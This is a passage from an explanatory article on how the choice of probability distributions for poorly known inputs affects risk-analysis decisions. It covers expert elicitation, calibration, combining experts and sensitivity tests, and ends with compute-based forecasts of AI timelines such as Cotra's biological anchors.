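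SHELF fits a curve by minimizing the squared differences between the expert's cumulative probabilities and the curve's, according to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026). For the engineer with a median of 0.003, the best-fitting lognormal matches the median and the 95th percentile almost exactly, but it gives values below 0.0001, the engineer's 5th percentile, a probability of about 2 in a million instead of 5 percent. That counts as an error of only 5 percentage points, and reducing it would add more squared error at the other two percentiles than it removed. The fitted curve's mean is about 0.0039, compared with 0.0027 for the lognormal through the engineer's 5th and 95th percentiles.

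Some distributions can be fitted to either two or three elicited values, and the choice can affect their width. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) compared beta distributions fitted both ways and found that those based on two values had wider probability intervals.

The best protection against a bad fit is to show the expert what the fitted curve implies. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), an expert estimated how long he would take to translate pages of a book into Arabic. When he saw the fitted range for the fifth-quickest page out of 100, he thought the times were too long and changed his answers until he was satisfied. Gosling also recommends such feedback but warns that it can't make an expert's judgments perfectly precise.

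### Keelin's metalog

The metalog, which Tom Keelin introduced in 2016, can bend to fit more answers because the analyst can add terms to its formula. In a version for positive quantities, the value *x* at cumulative probability *p* is given by

ln *x* = *a*₁ + *a*₂*L* + *a*₃(*p* − 0.5)*L*, where *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Three quantiles give three equations for the three constants of a three-term metalog. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used metalogs for survey forecasts because a gamma distribution has only two parameters and typically can't match three quantiles.

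For the engineer's original answers of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, *a*₃ is zero and *a*₂ is 0.78. The metalog gives a chance of 1 in 362 that the accident probability exceeds 0.1, more than five times the lognormal's figure. The engineer gave no estimate for values above 0.1, so this difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

A metalog can also fit the answers with a median of 0.003. But if the engineer raised the median above about 0.0056 and kept the other answers, the three-term formula would produce values that fall as *p* rises, which is impossible for quantiles. The analyst would then need a different version of the metalog or a different curve.

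### The classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which he published in 1991, applies the maximum-entropy rule to the expert's quantiles instead of fitting a standard family of distributions. The rule uses a reference measure that Cooke calls the background (Cooke 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*). A uniform background gives a density that is flat between neighboring quantiles, and a log-uniform background gives one that is flat between them on a logarithmic scale.

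To set the curve's endpoints, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles, and the true value if it is known, then extends it at both ends by a fixed share of its length, usually 10 percent. For a log-uniform background, the analyst does the same calculation on the logarithms of the values.

For the engineer's original answers, the uniform background gives a range from −0.00089 to 0.01099, which the analyst has to cut off at zero because a probability can't be negative. The log-uniform background gives a range from about 0.000063 to 0.0158. The table compares all the curves that pass through 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, with the metalog's impossible values above 1 reset to 1.

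| Curve | Expected yearly loss | Chance above 0.005 | Chance above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $26.6 million | 12.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Log-uniform | $25.1 million | 18.5% | 0 |
| Metalog for positive quantities | $33.6 million | 11.3% | 1 in 362 |
| Classical model, uniform background | $32.5 million | 30% | 0 |
| Classical model, log-uniform background | $25.7 million | 18.5% | 0 |

A regulator who allows at most a 20 percent chance that the accident probability exceeds 0.005 would reject the plant under the classical model's uniform background but accept it under every other curve.

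Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest a log-uniform background when the experts' answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude. The engineer's answers span only two, so the background would be uniform under this rule. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that there is "no theory behind the choice", and say that analysts choose from experience and can test the choice afterwards.

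The 10 percent extension, called the overshoot, is also a convention. The table shows the expected yearly loss for three sizes of overshoot.

| Overshoot | Uniform background | Log-uniform background |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32.5 million | $25.7 million |
| 50% | $33.5 million | $38.9 million |
| 100% | $34.7 million | $127 million |

The overshoot barely matters with a uniform background. But with a log-uniform one, an overshoot of 100 percent moves the upper endpoint from 0.0158 to 1, and most of the expected loss then comes from the top 5 percent of the probability. The engineer's three answers are the same in every cell, so the differences again come from the analyst's choice of scale and endpoints.

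One expert's answers can change another expert's curve, because the endpoints depend on the whole panel. If a colleague gives a 95th percentile of 0.1, the upper endpoint under the uniform background rises to about 0.11. The top 5 percent of the engineer's probability then spreads from 0.01 to 0.11, and the expected loss calculated from the engineer's curve rises from $32.5 million to $57 million a year.

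According to Hanea and Nane, when experts give zero as the 5th percentile of a very small quantity, analysts usually shift it by something like 10⁻⁸ so that the software will accept it. This shift is harmless with a uniform background but can matter with a log-uniform one. There, if the median is 0.001, a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁸ implies a 32 percent chance that the accident probability is below 1 in 100,000.

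Hanea and Nane defend the classical model's curve by arguing that fitting a standard family adds information that may not agree with the expert's views. This is a fair objection to using a lognormal without examining it, but the classical model's flat density, which stops suddenly just beyond the outer quantiles, may not match those views either.

### What does "low to high" mean?

All these methods assume that the analyst knows which quantiles the expert has given, but people often ask just for a "low" and a "high" value. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts for the lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates of price changes. The researchers told the experts that they would treat the lowest and highest values as a 90 percent range and the best estimate as the median. Without such an explanation, one expert might give a 10th percentile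 as the "lowest plausible" value and another might give an absolute minimum.

Suppose the engineer says only that the accident probability is between 0.0001 and 0.01. The expected yearly loss depends on how much probability the analyst puts inside that range:

| Probability inside the range | Lognormal | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50 million | $30.8 million |
| 90% | $26.6 million | $25.1 million |
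| 99% | $14.9 million | $21.8 million |
| 100% | No fit | $21.5 million |

The lognormal is much more sensitive because moving probability outside the range stretches its unlimited upper tail. The safety system is worth more than twice its price if the range covers 80 percent of the probability, but the owners should reject it if the range covers 99 percent. Asking the engineer one more question could settle which reading is right, and would take much less work than any refinement of the curve.

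### How well experts' ranges match the truth

An expert's 90 percent range may contain the true value much less than 90 percent of the time, even if the range is clearly defined. In the classical model, the analyst tests for this by asking experts calibration questions from their own field, using questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. If an expert's quantiles are accurate, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th percentile and the median, 45 percent between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5 percent above the 95th.

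The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert's results would differ from the expected shares by chance at least as much as the observed results do. For observed shares *s*ᵢ, expected shares *p*ᵢ and *N* questions, the analyst calculates 2*N* × the sum of *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) and compares it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss two true values, one on each side, scores 0.83 if the other eight are split evenly around the medians. Four misses, evenly split, give 0.10, and six give about 0.002.

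Most experts tested have been poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05, a conventional threshold for poor calibration. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) analyzes the 49 later studies in the same collection, which involved 530 experts and 580 calibration variables. Only 26 percent of those experts reached 0.05. If all of them had been accurate and the test's assumptions had held, about 95 percent should have reached it.

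An expert can miss four values out of ten and still pass, so these failures usually reflect large errors. An expert can fail because their ranges are too narrow, but also because their medians are consistently too high.

The test also assumes that the calibration questions are independent. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that researchers often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. A single unexpected event can then push many answers in the same direction, so an expert who was wrong about one thing appears wrong about many. In his simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68 percent of accurate experts.

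Calleo estimated the dependence between questions in three social-science studies and found that their 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Suppose 40 percent of 20 true values fall outside an expert's ranges, half above and half below. The ordinary score is 0.006, but if the 20 questions are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the corrected score is 0.058, just above the threshold.

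Cooke had defended the independence requirement on the grounds that whoever commissions a study needs experts who don't have to learn from the results as they go. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Calleo's objection, since even an expert who makes the best possible use of the evidence can face questions with related errors. Still, if 20 related questions provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, a rough correction implies that about 20 percent of accurate experts would fail the ordinary test. In the later studies 74 percent failed, so dependence of that size can't explain most of the failures.

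### Would wider ranges help?

If an expert's ranges are too narrow, widening them makes them contain the truth more often. It is harder to know how much to widen them and what to assume about the added tail.

Suppose the engineer's 90 percent ranges contain only 60 percent of the true values on calibration questions. The analyst could treat the engineer's range from 0.0001 to 0.01 as the middle 60 percent instead of the middle 90 percent. Under a log-uniform distribution, the expected loss rises from $25 million to $60 million a year. Under a lognormal, it rises from $27 million to $234 million, even with impossible values reset to 1. The calibration questions may justify the extra width, but they provide little evidence about which distribution's tail is right.

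There is indirect evidence that wider distributions are better calibrated. An equal-weight average of the experts' distributions is usually wider than most of the individual distributions, and in Cooke's 49 studies, these averages failed the calibration test only twice. But averaging can also cancel out errors in the experts' medians, so this result doesn't show that widening each expert's range would work as well.

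Another approach is to estimate the amount of widening from past errors. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* describes work comparing successive measurements of quantities such as particle masses and lifetimes, using only cases where the new measurement was much more precise than the old one. The comparison shows how far the truth tended to lie outside the stated uncertainties. It left out errors of more than ten standard deviations to exclude most blunders, but a blunder may be what matters in a risk assessment. Physicists' measurement errors may also be a poor guide to the error in an engineer's guess about a rare accident.

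Widening is therefore worthwhile when a group of experts has a record of giving ranges that are too narrow, and the analyst can estimate the correction from that record. There is much weaker support for applying the same correction to every expert. About a quarter of the experts in Cooke's later studies passed the test without any correction, and a fixed one would widen their ranges unnecessarily.

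### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

When several experts answer the same question, the analyst usually has to combine their distributions. The analyst can average either the probabilities that the experts give to each set of values or the experts' quantiles. With quantile averaging, for example, the combined 5th percentile is the average of the experts' 5th percentiles.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a 90 percent range of 5 to 6, although each expert gave that interval at most a 5 percent chance. Averaging their probabilities keeps about half the probability near each expert's range and puts at most 5 percent between 5 and 6.

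*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance, which can help if averaging probabilities would make the forecast too wide. But the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' means are, and that distance is often the best sign that the experts don't know the answer.

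In Cooke's 49 studies, the average of quantiles failed the calibration test 28 times, compared with 2 for the average of probabilities. The result of averaging quantiles also depends on the scale. If two experts give median yearly accident probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the average is about 0.005 on the ordinary scale and 0.001 on the logarithmic scale. Averaging the corresponding waiting times of 10,000 and 100 years gives 5,050 years, or a yearly probability of about 0.0002. Averaging probabilities gives the same combined distribution on every scale.

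Averaging experts' probabilities can also give better single estimates than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number, 200. Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging the distributions and then taking the median.

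The classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold get no weight. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 studies by setting the weights with 80 percent of the calibration questions and scoring the combined distribution on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies.

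This result should be interpreted cautiously because the test used the same measure, calibration multiplied by information, that determined the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison, in which the classical model won 44 of 45 cases, for the same reason. In the later test, performance weights won because they gave narrower distributions, although equal weights had the better average calibration score (0.54 compared with 0.43).

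Performance weights have some support under a different scoring rule. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested its method of combining experts on 45 earlier studies, scoring by the logarithm of the probability density given to the true value. It found a 99.9 percent probability that its method had a higher average score than equal weights, but only a 66 percent probability that it beat the classical model. This suggests that the classical model's advantage over equal weights isn't just due to Cooke's own score, though these results don't compare the two directly.

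When experts' ranges don't overlap at all, such as 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, no set of weights can resolve the disagreement. Penn recommends measuring how much the experts' distributions overlap before combining them, and reporting a genuine disagreement separately. The analyst can then run the model once for each expert, so the owners can see whether the disagreement affects their decision.

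## Which results depend on the choice, and how to test for it

Analysts can test any doubtful choice of distribution, not only one that experts disagree about, by running the model under each candidate and comparing the resulting decisions. The shape of an input makes little difference only for some models and some outputs, which can be identified fairly precisely. Many analysts expect shape to matter little, and EPA's rule of thumb that ranges matter more than shapes suggests the same.

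### When the shape makes little difference

The shape of the input distributions matters least when a model combines many independent inputs of similar width, its output changes smoothly with each input, and the decision depends on the middle of the output distribution.

Suppose a model multiplies twelve independent inputs, each log-uniform over a factor of ten. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the inputs' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities with similar spreads is approximately normal, almost regardless of their individual distributions. The product is therefore approximately lognormal.

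The table compares this product with an exact lognormal and with a single log-uniform input. All three have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on the logarithmic scale, so the single input has to span about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

| | Product of twelve log-uniform inputs | One log-uniform input | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile ÷ median | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| Mean ÷ median | 12.7 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
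| Chance of exceeding 10,000 times the median | 1 in 117,000 | 0 | 1 in 32,000 |

With twelve inputs, switching from log-uniform to lognormal leaves the 95th percentile almost unchanged and raises the mean by 11 percent. With one input, the same switch doubles the mean. The far tail depends on the shape of the input distribution in both cases.

The choice of distribution also tends to matter less for narrow inputs. In *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, Haas (1997) compared the lognormal with three other skewed distributions and found that their upper tails differed less when the standard deviation was smaller than the mean. Inputs like body weight meet that condition, but poorly constrained parameters usually don't. The standard deviation of a log-uniform exceeds its mean once the ceiling is about 46 times the floor, and that of a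 lognormal does so at an error factor of about 4.

Measurements seldom determine a distribution's shape either. Haas found that reliably telling these distributions apart takes more than 200 samples. EPA warns against running goodness-of-fit tests on a long list of candidates, choosing the best-fitting one, and reporting that the tests did not reject it. Such tests are better at detecting bad fits than at identifying good ones.

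### Thresholds and tails

Smoothness matters because many models contain a threshold. Suppose engineers know only that the highest flood a plant will ever face is between 4 and 8 metres. They could use a uniform distribution over that range or a symmetric triangular one that peaks at 6 metres. If damage rose linearly with water height, both would give the same expected damage, because both have a mean of 6 metres. But if the plant has a wall 7.8 metres high and suffers damage only when water comes over it, the uniform distribution gives a 5 percent chance of damage and the triangular one gives 0.5 percent.

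Regulators often ask this kind of question. According to Bolado and Tarantola, the most common decision criteria are the expected value of an output and the probability that it exceeds some limit. One of their examples is a requirement that the chance of failing to supply protected gas customers on at least one day of the year be below 5 percent.

Hamed and Bedient (1997), in *On the Effect of Probability Distributions of Input Variables in Public Health*, tested how the shape of the input distributions affected an earlier analysis of the cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with benzene. They gave the uncertain inputs normal, lognormal and uniform distributions, and calculated the probability that the risk exceeded a threshold. The choice of distribution had a moderate effect when the threshold was the median from the original analysis, and a much greater effect when it was the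 95th percentile.

A single input is enough to reproduce the pattern. The distributions below all have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the thresholds are percentiles of the lognormal.

| Chance of exceeding | Lognormal | Normal | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lognormal's median | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| Its 95th percentile | 5% | 2.9% | 0 |
| Its 99th percentile | 1% | 0.04% | 0 |

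These distributions are narrow by the standards of this subject, and they still disagree completely about whether the highest threshold can be crossed.

Hamed and Bedient also found that the choice of distribution never changed how the inputs ranked by importance. If that holds more widely, an analyst can use rough distributions to find out which inputs matter, then refine only those inputs' distributions. But this is one case study, and a ranking can stay the same even when the importance of each input changes a great deal.

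Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, concluded that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than including or omitting correlations does. This is useful for analysts who worry only about correlation, but it can't be a general rule. For two backup pumps whose unknown failure rate has an error factor of 10, assuming that both share the same rate makes losing both seven times as likely as assuming that their rates are independent.

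### One dominant input

When a model multiplies its inputs, an analyst can work out in advance which of them dominate the uncertainty in the result. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the logarithm of the product is the sum of the variances of the inputs' logarithms. A log-uniform distribution over *k* orders of magnitude is a uniform distribution of width *k* on the logarithmic scale. Its standard deviation on that scale is *k*/√12, or about 0.29*k*, and its variance is *k*²/12, so a log-uniform input that spans twice as many orders of magnitude as another contributes four times as much variance.

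Suppose we replace the fixed $10 billion accident cost with the number of households evacuated, between 10,000 and 100,000, multiplied by the cost per household, between $100,000 and $1 million. The yearly accident probability still lies between 1 in a million and 1 in a hundred. If all three inputs are log-uniform, their widths are 1, 1 and 4 orders of magnitude, and the variances of their logarithms are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 16. The accident probability contributes 16/18 of the total variance, or 89 percent. The other two inputs contribute so little that the central limit theorem does little to reduce the result's dependence on the shape chosen for the accident probability's distribution.

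Lopsided models like this seem to be common. Maddalena and McKone report that a fairly small number of inputs control most of the scenarios used to assess people's exposure to pollutants. They suggest that reviewers examine those inputs closely. For any input that contributes less than a few percent of the output's variance, they think it is enough to check that the centre and approximate range are reasonable.

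This is sensible advice for saving effort, but it has two weaknesses when inputs are poorly constrained. One is that the shares depend on the distributions under test. If the analyst gives the accident probability a uniform distribution over the same range, most of the distribution falls in the top factor of ten. The standard deviation of the parameter's logarithm drops from 1.15 orders of magnitude to 0.43, and its share of the variance drops from 89 to 53 percent. The accident probability then looks much less important, although the evidence about it has not changed.

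The other weakness is that an input that contributes little to the variance can still change the decision when the result is close to the threshold. Borgonovo (2006), in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*, compares several ways of ranking inputs and uses an example to show the limits of output variance as a guide. In the accident example, with three log-uniform inputs, the expected loss is $16.6 million a year, so the owners would not buy the $20 million safety system. The number of households contributes less than 6 percent of the variance of the logarithm of the loss. Yet if the analyst makes that one input uniform over the same range, the expected loss rises to $23.3 million and the owners should buy the system.

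### Five tests

The tests below start with the one that requires the least work. To keep the numbers simple, they all use the earlier example of an accident with a fixed cost of $10 billion and a log-uniform yearly probability.

1. Move each endpoint by a factor of ten, in both directions.
2. Swap the shape while holding a few quantiles fixed.
3. Spread the probability evenly on a different scale.
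4. Let the distribution vary over a whole class of plausible ones.
5. Work out which distribution would reverse the decision, and ask whether anyone believes it.

Here are the results of the first three:

| Distribution of the yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Buy the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | $10.9 million | No |
| Floor lowered to 1 in 10 million | $8.7 million | No |
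| Floor raised to 1 in 100,000 | $14.5 million | No |
| Ceiling lowered to 1 in 1,000 | $1.4 million | No |
| Ceiling raised to 1 in 10 | $86.9 million | Yes |
| Triangular on the logarithmic scale, same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | $11.6 million | No |
| Lognormal, same percentiles, values above 1 reset to 1 | $22.1 million | Yes |
| Uniform over the probability | $50 million | Yes |
| Uniform over the time between accidents | $0.09 million | No |

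In the endpoint test, only the ceiling affects the decision, so that is where the engineers should direct further work.

The second test keeps the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at about 1 in 630,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 160, which separates the effect of the distribution's shape from the effect of its width. Replacing the log-uniform with a much wider lognormal would mix the two effects. With the percentiles fixed, the triangular distribution barely changes the expected loss, while the lognormal's long tail doubles it, another sign that the expected loss is sensitive to the ceiling.

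A failed scale test needs more interpretation. Two of the scales give very different answers, but the engineers may have good reasons to reject both. For example, a uniform distribution over the time between accidents puts 90 percent of its probability on waits of more than 100,000 years. If nobody believes that, the low figure in the last row doesn't undermine the conclusion.

Random sampling can also produce differences that look like effects of the distribution's shape. With 10,000 draws from the lognormal in the table, the computed expected loss is typically off by about $2 million, so some runs would fall below $20 million by chance. EPA advises analysts to use more draws than they think necessary, repeat the simulation with separate sequences of random numbers, and record the seeds. A million draws would reduce the typical error here to about $200,000.

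### Varying a whole class of distributions

Trying a few alternative distributions can miss one that would change the conclusion. Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single distribution with a class of distributions and finds the lowest and highest results that any of them gives.

One common class keeps most of the original distribution and lets the rest take any form. Suppose the analyst trusts the log-uniform for 90 percent of the probability and lets the other 10 percent vary freely within the same range. Expected loss is lowest when that 10 percent is all at the floor and highest when it is all at the ceiling. It ranges from $9.8 million to $19.8 million a year, so the owners would still decline the safety system, though only narrowly.

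The result also depends on which class of distributions is tested. Suppose the engineers are confident that each factor of ten in the range has a 25 percent probability, but have no view on how the probability is spread within it. The expected loss can then be as low as $2.8 million, if all the probability is at the bottom of each interval, or as high as $27.8 million, if it is all at the top. Few engineers would believe either extreme. Choosing the class therefore takes judgment, because one that is too broad will make any decision look sensitive to the distribution, and one that is too narrow will hide that sensitivity.

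Perrin (2020) discusses a case in which one distribution in the class is the true one but nobody knows which. He recommends looking at how the result varies across the class, preferably through its quantiles, because a single average would hide the uncertainty about the distribution. This requires assigning probabilities to the distributions. Ferson and colleagues object that the analyst must then choose a shape for this second layer of probabilities, which brings back the original problem. Reporting only the lowest and highest results avoids that choice.

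Ten inputs with five candidate distributions each give almost ten million combinations. Varying one input at a time takes only 41 runs but can miss cases where two modest changes push the result the same way. A reasonable compromise is to vary the few dominant inputs together and the others singly. An analyst who would rather not choose a distribution can carry upper and lower bounds on the probabilities through the calculation.

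### Asking what would reverse the decision

The last test works backwards. The safety system is worth its price if the mean yearly probability is above 0.002, so the analyst looks for believable distributions with that mean. There are several ways to get there:

- Keep the log-uniform and the floor, and raise the ceiling from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50.
- Keep the range, and raise the chance that the yearly probability is above 1 in 1,000 from 25 percent to about 49 percent.
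- Keep the log-uniform for most of the probability, and move slightly more than 10 percent of it to the ceiling.

An engineer who has never thought about logarithmic scales or entropy may well have a view on whether 1 in 50 is out of the question, or whether the yearly probability has an even chance of being above 1 in 1,000. If the engineer finds a doubled ceiling quite plausible, $10.9 million is a poor basis for rejecting the system, however carefully the analyst chose the distribution. If the system's price were $200 million, no distribution within the original range could justify it, so the choice among them would not matter.

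### What to disclose

EPA's deputy administrator signed a policy on probabilistic analysis on May 15, 1997, according to EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments*. The agency's guiding principles from the same year set out what an acceptable assessment has to contain. For input distributions, the main requirements are:

- a table and graphs of every distribution, with the reasons for choosing it and a statement of whether it represents variability, lack of knowledge or both;
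- the results of the sensitivity analysis, including the reasons for fixing any input at a single value;
- a discussion of correlations between inputs and, where data are lacking, results for several assumed correlations;
- an account of how good the information about the tails is, and of whether the tails of the output are numerically stable;
- enough detail about data, formulas and software for someone else to reproduce the results.

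EPA also wants analysts to say when a distribution is based on expert judgment, because readers may otherwise assume it is as reliable as one based on measurements. Analysts should highlight any such distribution that appreciably affects the outcome.

EPA tells analysts to choose the widest family of distributions consistent with what they know and, for important parameters, to test other shapes. This advice needs care when ranges are very wide. Extending a range downwards can lower the estimated risk, so testing other shapes is essential.

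EPA also asks for a traditional calculation with single values, to compare with the Monte Carlo results. It says a major difference between the two usually means the data or methods have changed. For the accident, the median probability gives $1 million a year and the mean of the distribution gives $10.9 million, even though the data and model are identical. A reader who sees both figures needs to be told that the whole difference comes from the skew of the input distribution.

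More recent guidance puts more weight on whether conclusions hold when the prior changes. Penn reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods calls for companies to show this for their trials. Analysts of such trials commonly present results under a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one beside the main analysis. Risk analysts could easily do the same, and the tests matter even more to them because a trial at least produces data that can correct a bad prior.

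A useful disclosure for the accident would state that one analyst chose the log-uniform shape and both endpoints by judgment, with almost no accident record to go on. It would also give the expected loss as $10.9 million a year and note that the safety system becomes worth buying if the upper endpoint is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 100.

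## Forecasts of AI timelines from training compute

Some forecasters estimate when AI will transform the economy from the amount of computation needed to train a system capable of doing so. They measure this computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. If they knew how many FLOP the training required and how fast computing power was growing, they could work out when a developer would be able to afford it. There are good records of the growth, but plausible values for the requirement span more than ten orders of magnitude.

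The *Direct Approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, divides a timeline forecast into four parts: spending on training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. Spending and prices determine how many physical FLOP a developer can buy. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply physical compute by this efficiency gain and call the result effective compute. If a developer uses ten times as many FLOP as before, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold.

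### A toy forecast

In this invented example, the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. A forecaster gives the requirement for transformative AI a log-uniform distribution from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a requirement *R* after log₁₀(*R*/10²⁷)/log₁₀(*g*) years. The table uses *g* = 3.6, roughly what forecasters expected a few years ago, and *g* = 10.7, a later estimate of actual growth.

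| Distribution of the requirement | Median requirement | Median wait at 10.7× a year | Median wait at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ | 7 years | 13 years |
| Log-uniform, 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 years | 8 years |
| Uniform, 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 13 years | 25 years |

The uniform distribution is absurd here. It favours the top factor of ten so heavily that, at the faster growth rate, it implies a 90 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during a one-year period that begins more than twelve years from now.

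The log-uniform distribution makes every year equally likely until compute reaches the ceiling. The wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so its mean equals its median, and moving either the floor or the ceiling by a factor of ten shifts the mean and median by the same amount. In the accident example, by contrast, the ceiling affected the expected loss far more than the floor did.

The forecast date also moves later as time passes without transformative AI. If it has not arrived after four years at the faster rate, the forecaster rules out the compute requirements that developers have already passed. The median wait is then another 4.8 years, which moves the median date from about year 7 to about year 9, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

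### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. TAI means transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She used six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors, to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms.

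Three of the anchors assume a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The training requirement is then

FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A subjective second is a second of the system's experience when it runs at human speed. The horizon is roughly how long the system has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to carry out a research project might require feedback on years of work. Cotra estimated the number of horizons from how the amount of data needed to train existing networks grows with their size.

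The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and divided the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three bins, each with its own log-uniform distribution:

| Bin | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years) | 1 year |

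Her text gives the lower end of the long bin as 8.8 hours, which looks like a slip. With that lower end, the median would be about two months instead of the year she states, and the bin would span 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of three. A lower end of a million seconds fits both the one-year median and the span of three orders of magnitude.

Cotra gave the short, medium and long bins about 31, 46 and 23 percent of the total probability for these three anchors, whereas a single log-uniform distribution over the whole range would give each bin a third. Weighting the bins separately is a reasonable way to add judgment to a log-uniform, though the result depends on where she put the boundaries.

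The other anchors start from different biological quantities:

- The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain by a billion seconds of growing up, which gives 10²⁴. Cotra then raised the median a thousandfold, again "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems need far more data than people do.
- The genome anchor assumes about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million, with a log-uniform horizon from 1 to 32 years.
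- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors, treating the average ancestor as something like a tiny worm. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Here are her medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
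| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

Cotra also chose the width of these distributions by judgment. In an online discussion of her draft, she said she aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of an anchor, then divided that uncertainty between the size of the system and the amount of data it needs.

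She corrected the low end using AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore removed all the probability below 10²³ FLOP, none above 10²⁷, and a gradually shrinking share in between, so that a requirement of 10²⁵ kept half its original probability. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10 percent of the short-horizon one, but hardly changed the others.

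The last row of the table covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive this century, so she did not have to decide how far above the anchor the requirement might be. She thought a weight of 25 percent on this possibility would also be defensible. If the other weights shrank in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from almost 80 percent to about 66 percent.

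According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report, her forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. She also ran the model with more conservative and more aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probabilities for 2036 as 2 percent with the conservative inputs, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with the aggressive inputs.

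### Does evolution supply a ceiling?

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra's report by treating its anchors as soft upper bounds that do not pinpoint a date. On this view, if evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, developers who could imitate evolution should not need more. Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, wrote it in response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks evolution's computation is irrelevant because human engineers use computation so differently. Yudkowsky also suspected that the report had enough adjustable parameters to produce a forecast of about thirty years, which he says is what AI forecasters usually predict.

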